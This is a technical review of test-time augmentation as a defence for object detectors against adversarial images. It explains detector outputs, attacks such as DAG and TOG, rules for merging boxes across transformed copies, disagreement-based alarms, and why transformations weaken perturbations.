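# Test-time augmentation as a defence against adversarial examples in object detection

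## Object detectors, the attacks on them, and test-time augmentation

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Driverless cars, surveillance cameras and robots use detectors to find an unknown number of objects in a scene. Like other neural networks, detectors fail on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer.

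Test-time augmentation is one of the simpler defences to try against adversarial images. It runs a trained model, unchanged, on the original image and several transformed copies (mirrored, cropped or enlarged), then merges the outputs. Engineers adopted it to raise accuracy. It might also work as a defence, because a perturbation fitted to one exact arrangement of pixels may be less effective on the transformed copies. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and rarely on detectors.

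### From an image to a list of boxes

A detector produces far more boxes than it returns. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the process for YOLOv3, a widely used detector. The network divides the image into grids of several resolutions, and each grid cell produces several candidate boxes. Each candidate has a centre, a width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each class. Its confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class probability. The detector first drops candidates below a confidence threshold. Many of those left can cover the same object, so it then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes others that overlap it beyond a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

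YOLO and SSD are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first run a region proposal network, which marks regions likely to hold an object, and then classify and refine each proposal. Transformer-based detectors such as DETR predict the final set of boxes directly. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that these detectors do not need NMS because their training pairs predictions with real objects one to one.

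The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two boxes divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a car fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels would lower it to 0.33. Many benchmarks count a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the object's true box exceeds 0.5.

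Average precision (AP) scores the whole list of reported boxes. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Say the test images hold two cars and the detector reports three boxes, with scores of 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (wrong) and 0.6 (correct). Precision, computed down the list from the highest score, is 1 when the first car is found and 2/3 when the second is found. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.83. If an attack makes the detector miss the second car, AP falls to 0.5. If the attack instead adds a false box with a score of 0.95 and the detector still finds both cars, AP also falls to 0.5, so we can't tell from AP alone which kind of failure occurred. A false box that scores below 0.6 does not lower AP, because the detector has already found both cars by that point in the list.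 The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds, so their figures are lower and can't be compared with those from benchmarks that use a single threshold.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

Training a detector means adjusting its weights to shrink a loss with three parts: an objectness term (is there something in this box?), a location term (are the coordinates right?) and a classification term (is the label right?). An attacker who can compute gradients turns this around, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image. Each step of the TOG attacks takes the form

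$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'_t} \mathcal{L}^*(x'_t, O^*)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'_t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $O^*$ the output the attacker is aiming at, $\mathcal{L}^*$ the loss to reduce and $\alpha$ the step size. The operator $\Pi$ pulls the image back whenever it strays further than $\epsilon$ from the original. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

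An attack's budget limits the size of its change to the image, as measured by a norm. An L-infinity budget caps the change to any single pixel value. Chow and colleagues set it at 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. An L2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values. In a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, changing every value by 0.031 gives an L2 length of about 16. The attacker could reach the same length by changing about 260 of the 270,000 values from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone. A robustness figure for one norm therefore doesn't apply to the other.

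What the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with full knowledge of the model and its gradients. In a transfer attack, they compute it on one model and use it against another. An attacker may know every weight of the detector and still fail to account for the transformations that a defence adds around it. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defended system, including its transformations and merging rule.

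Papers use the term "grey-box" inconsistently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an attacker with partial knowledge of the model, perhaps its architecture but not its weights. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses it for an attacker who has the complete model but is unaware of the defence. The second attacker is much stronger against an undefended model, and neither is adaptive.

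### Attacks on labels, existence and position

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced, was one of the first attacks made for detectors. It is a mislabelling attack on two-stage models. For each proposal $n$ with true class $l_n$, the attacker picks a wrong class $l'_n$ at random and then reduces the sum

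$$\sum_n \left[f_{l_n}(x) - f_{l'_n}(x)\right]$$

in which $f$ is the score for a class before normalisation. This lowers the score of the true class and raises that of the wrong one. In terms of the training loss, DAG raises the classification term and doesn't target the other two.

Unlike a classifier, a detector with a region proposal network generates new proposals once the image changes, and it may classify these correctly despite the attack. To counter this, Xie and colleagues raised the NMS threshold in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90 while they computed the perturbation. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000, so most plausible boxes lay within a few pixels of one that the attack had covered. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes, the attack reduced the mAP of a VGG-based Faster R-CNN from 69.14%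 to 5.92%.

Two of their other experiments are relevant to any defence that transforms the image. In the first, they shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation before adding it, and mAP recovered to 68.68%. The noise was as strong as before, but it had almost no effect without its spatial arrangement. A shuffle is far more destructive than a mirror image or a slight zoom, so the result doesn't show how much disturbance is enough. In the second, they tested whether noise computed on one detector transfers to another. Noise from a detector with a ZFNet backbone lowered the VGG model's mAP only from 69.14% to 66.01%. Adding together the noise from two models worked better, lowering the mAP of a third architecture, R-FCN, from 78.06% to 67.25%.

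Winter and colleagues find that modern attacks transfer poorly from other architectures to transformer-based detectors. A defence tested only against transfer attacks may therefore have had little damage to repair.

TOG can produce three outcomes with the same method, and it works on one-stage detectors too. The table gives the mAP that Chow and colleagues measured on PASCAL VOC under white-box attacks that ran for ten steps on each image. The last row instead shows the result of a single "universal" perturbation, computed once from training images and added to every test image.

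| TOG attack | What it does to the loss | YOLOv3 (83.43% unattacked) | SSD512 (79.83% unattacked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Lowers the loss against an empty list of objects, so objectness scores fall | 0.31% | 9.90% |
| Fabrication | Raises the loss against the detector's own unattacked output, so false boxes appear | 1.41% | 8.34% |
| Mislabelling | Lowers the loss against the same boxes with the least likely label on each | 1.73% | 0.77% |
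| Universal vanishing | As for vanishing, over many images at once | 14.16% | 46.17% |

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) later narrowed the vanishing and fabrication attacks to the objectness term alone. The vanishing attack lowers the objectness error measured against an empty image, and the fabrication attack raises it. A defence that merges several outputs therefore faces opposite requirements for the two attacks. Keeping every box found in any copy helps to recover vanished objects, but it also lets in every fabricated one.

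Other attacks target the position of predicted boxes. In Chow and colleagues' formulation, Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) both lowers the objectness scores of region proposals and shifts their coordinates towards large false offsets, which raises the location term. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) describes a box-shifting attack that directly minimises the IoU between the predicted box and the true one.

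A success rate for such attacks can cover different kinds of failure. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) counts an attack as successful whenever no box of the right class reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the object. In one example on Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, its attack lowered the IoU of the box around a person from 0.95 to 0.44, while two rival attacks met the same criterion by making the detector miss the person altogether. Latency attacks flood NMS with false boxes to slow the detector down.

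That last box-shifting example used an adversarial patch, whereas DAG and TOG spread a faint change over the whole image. A patch confines the attack to one region, where pixels may change by any amount, so it is limited by its area rather than by an L-infinity budget. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a road sign or wear it on a shirt. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), a survey of defences, excludes patches because they follow a different threat model. A defence shown to remove faint noise therefore still has to be tested against patches.

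### From accuracy technique to defence

In image classification, test-time augmentation was long a detail in papers about something else. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, cite the example of Krizhevsky and colleagues, who averaged their network's predictions over ten patches of each image, five crops and their mirror images. *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) gives the general form:

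$$\tilde{y}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(g_i(x))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g_1, \dots, g_m$ are the transformations and $\tilde{y}$ is the merged output. Averaging usually helps, though not on every image. With 30 copies per image, Shanmugam and colleagues found a net gain for a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet, but a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed ended up wrong.

Averaging works for a classifier because every copy yields a list of class scores of the same length. A detector may find three boxes in one copy and five in another, with coordinates that refer to the transformed image. Test-time augmentation therefore has to map the boxes back to the original image and merge them into one list. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) did this with four slightly shifted copies, using NMS to merge the boxes. Accuracy rose for every method in the comparison,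 but inference took four times as long. *Synthetica* (2024), a paper on detection for robots, points out that people typically choose the transformations by trying them on the test set, so such accuracy gains may not hold in new scenes.

Test-time augmentation is easy to confuse with test-time adaptation and with the detection of adversarial inputs. Test-time adaptation, also abbreviated TTA, changes the model itself. *STFAR* (2023), for instance, continues to train a detector on the incoming test images so that it can handle corruptions nobody predicted. Adversarial input detection flags or filters out a suspicious image before the model acts on it. Test-time augmentation leaves the weights unchanged and is meant to return the right boxes even for an attacked image. In the survey's scheme of defences, it falls somewhere between preprocessing, which cleans the input, and ensembles, which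 combine several detectors. It uses a single detector and gets its variety from augmented copies of the image.

Guo and colleagues tried test-time augmentation as a defence for ImageNet classifiers in 2017. They cut 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224 by 224 image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the predictions. Four standard attacks had fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image. With the crops, it labelled 40–60% of the attacked images correctly, out of an expected maximum of 76%. But these attackers did not know about the crops. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that the team's own white-box attacks on its transformation defences failed, which the team attributed to the defences' randomness at test time. The team's failure to break its own defences is rather weak evidence that others would fail too.

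Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*. They used fixed flips and crops, which let gradients pass through freely, and attacked the whole system, including the averaging. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 16.18% to 29.81% at a weak L-infinity budget of 2/255. At the more usual 8/255, the average gain across seven classifiers that already had other defences was 2.04 percentage points. Accuracy on unattacked images hardly changed.

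The two studies differ in data, models and budgets, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the attacker's knowledge alone. Neither study tests a detector, where an attack can also remove, add or move a box. An evaluation on detectors should measure how much AP the transformed copies restore and against which attacker, how much running time they add, and how much they reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

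## Making the copies and merging the detections

To apply test-time augmentation to a detector, the system makes transformed copies of the image, runs the detector on each copy, maps the boxes back to the original image, groups boxes that appear to show the same object, and merges each group. In *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, Casado-García and Heras describe a version that works with any detector because it uses only the detector's output boxes, labels and scores.

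A classifier needs no mapping or grouping because its output has no positions. For a detector, changes to colour, brightness or contrast are easier to handle than flips and crops because they don't move the objects.

### Mapping boxes back to the original image

Let $(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$ be the pixel positions of a box's left, top, right and bottom edges, and let $W$ be the width of the original image. The table shows how to turn a box found in a copy into a box in the original.

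| Copy | Box in the original image |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | $(W - x_2,\; y_1,\; W - x_1,\; y_2)$ |
| Image scaled by a factor $s$ | $(x_1/s,\; y_1/s,\; x_2/s,\; y_2/s)$ |
| Crop whose top-left corner is at $(a, b)$ | $(x_1 + a,\; y_1 + b,\; x_2 + a,\; y_2 + b)$ |
| The same crop, then scaled by $s$ | $(x_1/s + a,\; y_1/s + b,\; x_2/s + a,\; y_2/s + b)$ |

The last row undoes the crop and the resize in reverse order. If a crop starts at (80, 40) and the system doubles its width and height, a box at (40, 20, 240, 220) in the copy maps back to (100, 50, 200, 150) in the original.

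The flip reflects a box's two horizontal coordinates and swaps them, because an object's left edge becomes its right edge in the mirror image. Casado-García and Heras store a box as its top-left corner plus a width $w$ and a height. Their printed formula moves the corner from $x$ to $W - x$, but the correct value is $W - x - w$. The printed formula would put every box one box-width too far to the right, where it would no longer overlap its counterpart from the original image. The error is probably only in the text, since flipped copies improved their results on one dataset.

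Upright boxes cannot be mapped back exactly after an image is rotated, unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. If an image of a square object 100 pixels wide is rotated by 10 degrees, the smallest upright box around the object is about 116 pixels wide. Rotating that box back and drawing an upright box around it gives a width of about 134 pixels and an IoU with the true box of only 0.56. In Casado-García and Heras's tests on PASCAL VOC, adding a flip and a 10-degree rotation lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 0.69 to 0.53, whereas colour changes left it at 0.69. Loose boxes may partly explain the drop, though the test did not separate the rotation from the flip. The merging code in *merge augs*, from the open-source detection library OneDL MMDetection, handles only flips and changes of size.

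Crops raise a different problem because they can cut through an object or leave it out. A copy that leaves out an object is not evidence that the object is absent from the image, so a rule that counts how many copies agree should count only those in which the object could have appeared.

The mapping takes little time. *Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Top-View Fisheye Images* (2020), which merges boxes from two differently arranged views of each image, reports that mapping and NMS take about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with about 30 for the detector.

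### Four merging rules

Once all the boxes are in the same coordinate frame, the simplest way to merge them is to pool them in one list and run NMS. Ultralytics' *Test-Time Augmentation (TTA)*, a guide to the feature in the YOLOv5 detector, describes this approach with a left-right flip and three image sizes. MMDetection's *merge augs* does the same for region proposals. It undoes the flip and the scaling, joins the lists, runs NMS and keeps the highest-scoring boxes up to a set limit.

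Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, write NMS as a rule for changing scores:

$$s_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) < N_t \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) \ge N_t \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is the highest-scoring box left in the list, $b_i$ is any other box, $s_i$ is its score and $N_t$ is the overlap limit. NMS applies the rule to each class separately.

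The weakness of this rule is that two real objects can overlap. If one horse stands partly behind another, NMS may delete the second horse. Soft-NMS lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of setting it to zero. The linear version multiplies the score by $1 - \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i)$ once the overlap reaches $N_t$, and the Gaussian version applies a smooth penalty at every overlap:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i \, e^{-\mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i)^2/\sigma}$$

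where $\sigma$ controls how steep the penalty is. Bodla and colleagues tried the Gaussian version on a detector that already merged several image sizes, and AP on the COCO benchmark rose from 39.8% to 40.9%.

Both of these methods choose among existing boxes. Weighted boxes fusion, which Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, introduced, builds a new box from all of them:

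1. Put the boxes from all $N$ copies in one list and sort them by score, highest first.
2. Compare each box in turn with the fused boxes made so far. If the IoU with one of them exceeds a threshold (0.55 was close to the best value in the team's experiments), add the box to that cluster. Otherwise, start a new cluster.
3. After each addition, recompute the fused box from the $T$ boxes now in its cluster. Its score $C$ is their average score, and each coordinate $X$ is an average weighted by score:

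$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} C_i, \qquad X = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} C_i X_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} C_i}$$

4. At the end, multiply each fused score by $\min(T, N)/N$. This lowers the score of a box that the detector found in only a few of the copies.

Casado-García and Heras merge detections by voting. They first group boxes that have the same class and an IoU above 0.5. Their "affirmative" rule keeps every group, which makes it nearly the same as pooled NMS. The "consensus" rule keeps groups with more than $m/2$ boxes, where $m$ is the number of copies, and the "unanimous" rule keeps only those with exactly $m$. NMS then reduces each remaining group to a single box.

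A group's size can overstate how many copies agree. Casado-García and Heras discard the record of which copy each box came from, so two overlapping boxes from one copy count as two votes. For example, the YOLOv5 settings in the Ultralytics guide delete boxes only above an IoU of 0.6, so two boxes of the same class with an IoU of 0.55 would both be kept in one copy and then grouped together. An attacker could exploit this by fabricating boxes in overlapping pairs. Weighted boxes fusion has the same problem whenever a cluster holds no more than $N$ boxes. Counting at most one box per copy would fix it.

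On unattacked images, the choice between pooling and fusion makes little difference. Solovyev and colleagues ran an EfficientDet-B7 detector on COCO images and their mirror images, and tuned each merging rule by grid search. The original images alone gave an mAP of 52.1%. Merging the detections from both gave 52.1% with soft-NMS, 52.3% with NMS and 52.6% with weighted boxes fusion. Soft-NMS may do poorly here because the mirror image adds a duplicate detection of each object, and soft-NMS lowers the scores of duplicates without removing them. Fusion is still used to merge copies, for example in *Annotation Free Spacecraft Detection and Segmentation using Vision Language Models* (2026), which argues that NMS discards useful predictions when boxes overlap.

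### One object in three copies

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. The image is 640 pixels wide, and the system uses the original, a mirror image and a brightened copy. In the original, the detector finds a car at (100, 50, 200, 150) with a score of 0.9. In the mirror image, it finds a car at (445, 52, 545, 148) with a score of 0.6. It finds nothing in the brightened copy.

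The inverse map for the flip gives $640 - 545 = 95$ and $640 - 445 = 195$, so the second box becomes (95, 52, 195, 148). Its IoU with the first box is 0.87, and every rule treats the two boxes as the same car. For the left edge of the fused box, the weighted average is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 95}{0.9 + 0.6} = 98$$

and the other edges follow in the same way. The average score is 0.75. Multiplying it by 2/3, because the detector found the car in two copies out of three, gives 0.5.

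| Merging rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled NMS | (100, 50, 200, 150), score 0.9 |
| Soft-NMS, linear | The same box at 0.9, plus (95, 52, 195, 148) at 0.08 |
| Weighted boxes fusion | (98, 50.8, 198, 149.2), score 0.5 |
| Majority vote, then NMS | (100, 50, 200, 150), score 0.9 |
| Unanimous vote | No detection |

The positions are nearly the same under NMS and fusion, but the scores differ. A vehicle that brakes only for boxes scoring above 0.6 will brake under NMS and drive on under fusion. Driving on is the wrong outcome if the car is real and an attack has hidden it in one copy, but the right one if the car is a fabrication.

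### How the merging rule affects each kind of attack

The same trade-off appears in a simple probability model. Suppose the detector reports a particular box in each of five copies with the same probability, independently of the other copies. The table gives the chance that the box is in the merged output. These figures are illustrative, not experimental results.

| Chance in each copy | Any copy is enough | Majority (at least 3 of 5) | All five copies |
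|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |

In the middle row, accepting a box from any copy raises the chance of finding a real pedestrian targeted by a vanishing attack from 40% to 92%, while a majority vote lowers it to 32%. If the box is fabricated instead, the false pedestrian appears 92% of the time when a box from any copy is accepted, and 32% of the time under a majority vote. A majority vote helps against vanishing attacks only if the detector still finds the object in more than half of the copies.

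The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because all the copies go through the same model and carry versions of the same perturbation. An attacker who knows about the copies will also try to make them fail together. If all five copies always had the same outcome, every rule would give 40% and the extra copies would be useless. If they shared one outcome half the time and were independent otherwise, accepting any copy would give 66% and a majority vote 36%.

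*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes a similar problem with classifiers. It combined three methods for detecting adversarial inputs and flagged an input if any of them did. The combination was not much more secure than the individual methods, because inputs that fooled one often fooled the others.

Casado-García and Heras trained a YOLO model to find stomata, the pores on plant leaves, and ran it on nine transformed copies of each of 450 unattacked test images.

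| Merging rule | False boxes | Missed stomata | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra copies | 2,341 | 1,239 | 0.90 |
| Any copy | 3,600 | 836 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 1,551 | 1,330 | 0.92 |
| Unanimous | 589 | 5,567 | 0.80 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number. The errors change in the directions that the probability model predicts. The majority rule removed about a third of the false boxes and added only 7% to the misses, because the detector found most real stomata in most copies. Under a strong vanishing attack it would no longer do so, and a rule tuned on ordinary images could be the wrong one. The paper leaves the use of its method against adversarial attacks to future work.

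The best rule on ordinary images also depends on the model. On PASCAL VOC, where the detectors made few false detections but missed many objects, accepting boxes from any copy worked best. Requiring unanimity across the colour changes reduced mAP to between 0.08 and 0.10 for all five models. One colour change may have caused this by badly disrupting the detectors, since a unanimous rule discards any object missed in even one copy.

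Mislabelling attacks cause problems for both NMS and the voting rules, because both compare only boxes of the same class. Suppose that, of five copies, the detector labels the same object a car in two, a truck in two and a van in one. Pooled NMS reports all three labels, while a majority vote reports nothing because no label has three votes. The majority vote therefore turns the mislabelling attack into a vanishing attack. Grouping boxes by position alone and then choosing a label would avoid this, but it could merge two different objects that overlap.

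Fusion has an advantage over NMS against attacks that move boxes. Suppose the detector correctly places a box from 100 to 200 pixels in two copies, with scores of 0.6, and an attack shifts it to 125–225 pixels in a third copy, with a score of 0.9. NMS keeps the shifted box, whose IoU with the true one is 0.6. Fusion averages the three boxes, weighted by score, so the result starts at about 111 pixels and has an IoU of 0.81. The shifted box still pulls the average towards it. Taking the median would avoid this.

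How much a single confident copy should affect the merged score is also an open question. Weighted boxes fusion gives a fabricated box that scores 1.0 in two of five copies a final score of 0.4, which is enough to pass a low confidence threshold, while a majority vote removes the box. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, studied the same choice for classifiers, using several separately trained models instead of copies. They note that newer attacks had broken earlier ensembles that combined the models' scores. Their own ensemble gave each model one vote for one label and classified 59.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. They chose models with diverse training losses. Test-time augmentation lacks this source of variety, so the gain may not carry over.

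Transformer-based detectors, which work without NMS, need another merging rule. *DINO* (2022), which introduced one such detector, reports that pooling the detections and applying NMS lowered its accuracy, because NMS can delete correct detections. Its alternative is to choose one main copy, match each of its boxes to the best-fitting box in every other copy, and average the matches. The gain was still disappointing compared with that for traditional detectors.

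Under this one-to-one rule, the main copy alone determines which objects are reported, and the other copies can only correct their positions. This has a consequence for security that the paper, which is about accuracy, does not discuss. If the main copy is the original image, an object that an attack has hidden there stays hidden, even if the detector finds it clearly in other copies. A fabricated box likewise stays in the list, even if no other copy produces a matching detection.

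### Learning how to merge

All of these rules are fixed by design. In *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, Cohen and Giryes (2021) instead trained a rule for image classifiers. They made 256 random copies of each image, varying the colour, position, size, blur and noise, and ran an unchanged classifier on every copy. They then fed the raw class scores from all the copies to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which jointly predict the label. They trained the forest on scores from ordinary images and from images altered by ten known attacks.

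The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-34 classifier on CIFAR-10. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.031. PGD, like TOG, is a step-by-step gradient attack.

| Images | No defence | Sum of scores over copies | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 94.92% | 91.68% | 93.76% |
| PGD, attacker unaware of the copies | 0.00% | 72.76% | 77.88% |
| PGD averaged over the copies | – | 5.12% | 22.32% |
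| Attack on an imitation of the whole system, forest included | – | 8.40% | 8.80% |

Most of the protection against the unaware attacker came from the copies. The forest added about five percentage points and recovered some of the accuracy that simple summing had lost on unattacked images. The comparison slightly favours the forest because its training included the same attacks, although Cohen and Giryes report that it generalised to other non-adaptive attacks. Neither method held up once the attacker took the copies into account. The forest's accuracy was 22.32% when the attacker didn't know about the forest, and most of that was lost when the attacker did.

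These results don't show how a forest would perform on a detector, where the number of boxes varies from copy to copy. The defence would first have to match boxes across copies, so that each candidate object had a fixed-length list of scores, with a zero wherever the detector missed it. An attacker could then target the matching step too, by moving boxes so that one object is split into several groups.

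### Disagreement as a warning

Merging discards the differences between copies, which can show how far to trust a detection. Magalhães (2022), in *Aleatoric Uncertainty with Test-Time Augmentation for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, measured these differences with a YOLOv5s detector on driving images. He varied contrast, gamma, brightness and blur, pooled the boxes and ran NMS. He then assigned to each final detection all the pooled boxes that had the same label and overlapped it enough.

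Each cluster yields two measures. The first is the entropy of the average class scores $q_k$, which is high when the scores are spread over several classes. The second comes from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the box coordinates, which grows as the boxes scatter:

$$H_{\text{class}} = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k, \qquad H_{\text{box}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma)$$

A lower overlap threshold for the clusters gave better estimates of position uncertainty, and a higher one gave better estimates of class uncertainty. The method beat two established ways of estimating uncertainty, one of which switches off random neurons at test time. Magalhães and Bernardino (2023) later published the work as a conference paper, *Quantifying Object Detection Uncertainty in Autonomous Driving with Test-Time Augmentation*. The method was designed to estimate ordinary uncertainty in driving scenes, and it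 can miss attacks because each cluster includes only boxes with the same label. A copy in which the label changes is therefore left out of the calculation and does not raise the class entropy.

*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reduces disagreement to one number for the whole image. For each pair of copies, the method takes every box in one copy, finds its highest IoU with any box in the other, sets values below 0.5 to zero, and averages the results. The score is the mean over all ordered pairs. In the car example above, the original and the mirror image score 0.87 in both directions, and the four pairs involving the brightened copy score zero, so the result is $(0.87 + 0.87)/6 = 0.29$. If the detector had also found exactly the original box in the brightened copy, the score would be 0.91.

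Manoharan and colleagues used the score to compare two detectors on 1,000 driving images without labels. The results favoured the same detector as three standard measures, which do need labels, in 91–94% of cases. That figure excludes the 82–93% of images on which the two detectors came out nearly equal. The team did not test the score on attacked images. The score compares only positions, so an attack that changes the predicted classes but leaves every box in place would not lower it.

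Researchers have for some years used disagreement between predictions to detect attacks on classifiers. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) compares the label of an image with the labels of copies whose inessential style it has edited, and treats inconsistency as a sign of an attack. *AEGIS* (2026) reviews this line of work and lists entropy, variance in the predictions and changes of label as the usual signals. It argues that most such methods can miss manipulations that fit the scene, because they rely on only a few measures of instability and ignore what the image means.

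An alarm can also compare two different kinds of output. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which uses a robust image classifier to estimate where objects are and raises an alert if an ordinary detector has no box for one of them. For certain objects, this defence is provable against patches that hide them, because the attacker would also have to defeat the robust classifier.

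Alarms based on transformed copies have no such second model. They can detect a perturbation that succeeds in some copies and fails in others, but they miss one that succeeds in all of them. They can also go off when there is no attack, since a small or half-hidden object may disappear from some copies. An alarm doesn't show which boxes are right, so a vehicle that receives one still needs a safe way to respond, such as slowing down.

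## Why transformed copies weaken a perturbation

Transformed copies can weaken a perturbation in three ways. Resizing or blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which can filter out a fine pattern before it reaches the model. Moving or rescaling the pattern can misalign it with the features it was fitted to. Merging the outputs means that one perturbation has to work on several copies at once.

Filtering, misalignment and averaging often occur together, but some transformations help to separate them. A left-right flip only rearranges pixels, so it filters nothing, and any protection it gives must come from misalignment or averaging. The same is true of a shift by a whole number of pixels, except at the border.

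### Filtering

Suppose a perturbation adds 8 brightness levels to every second column of pixels and subtracts 8 from the columns between. Shifting a copy by half a pixel replaces each value with the average of two neighbours, which cancels the perturbation exactly. After the same shift, a smooth wave that repeats every four pixels keeps 71% of its height, and one that repeats every eight keeps 92%. Most objects are many pixels wide, so mild filtering weakens them much less than it weakens fine noise.

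*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested this on DeepLab v2, a segmentation model that assigns a class to every pixel. Random JPEG compression and random blurring both restored much of the accuracy lost to a step-by-step gradient attack that was not designed to counter them. They changed the score on unattacked images by about 2% at most. But random colour changes and conversion to greyscale helped too, and neither blurs the image. The paper concludes that JPEG compression is just one of many changes to which networks are sensitive, and has no special power to remove perturbations. Most of these gains disappeared when the attack was designed to account for the transformations.

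An attacker who knows about the blur filter can use coarser patterns that survive it. Pérez and colleagues added blurred copies to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training (training on attacked images), and attacked the classifier and blur together. Robust accuracy fell from 53.11% to between 45.71% and 50.21%, depending on the filter. Clean accuracy fell by similar amounts, so the blurred copies probably lowered accuracy mainly because the classifier had not trained on blurred images.

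### Misalignment

Shifting an image by one pixel shifts the perturbation too, so it stays in the same place on the object. If a detector were perfectly shift equivariant, all its boxes, including the wrong ones, would move by one pixel and otherwise stay the same, so the shifted copy would be useless as a defence.

Real detectors are not perfectly equivariant. They downsample the image, so after a small shift each feature comes from slightly different pixels. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, merging copies shifted by at most one pixel raised the AP of CenterNet, a one-stage detector, by 1.0 point on unattacked images. The copies must have produced different boxes, because merging identical ones could not have raised the AP.

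Changing the scale of an image weakens a perturbation much more. DeepLab v2 can run on an image at full size, 75% and 50%, and keep the most confident prediction for each pixel. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* fitted perturbations to one size and tested them at others, with an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels. The table shows how much of its score on unattacked images the model kept under attack.

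| Size at which the model ran | Attack fitted to full size | Attack fitted to half size | Attack fitted to all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 15.5% | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| 75% | 89.9% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| All three, merged | 91.9% | 99.6% | 21.5% |

Shrinking an image also filters it, which may explain part of the first column. Filtering can't explain why the perturbation fitted to half size had no effect at full size, where the image was not shrunk. The paper's explanation is that convolutional networks are not invariant to scale, so their internal activations change considerably with image size.

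How tightly the attack fits the model also matters. The figures above are for an attack that takes many small steps. A single-step attack fitted to full size was weaker at that size, leaving 37.7% of the score, but more of its effect carried over to the merged model, which kept 62.3%. Strong white-box attacks may therefore look easiest to defeat with copies, as long as the attacker doesn't know about the copies. When the attacker did know (last column), the merged model kept 21.5% of its score, only slightly more than the 15.5–18.0% that each size kept under an attack fitted to it alone.

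*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance. The model has to recognise the object in every copy, or accuracy falls. But if it responds to every copy in exactly the same way, the perturbation works on all of them.

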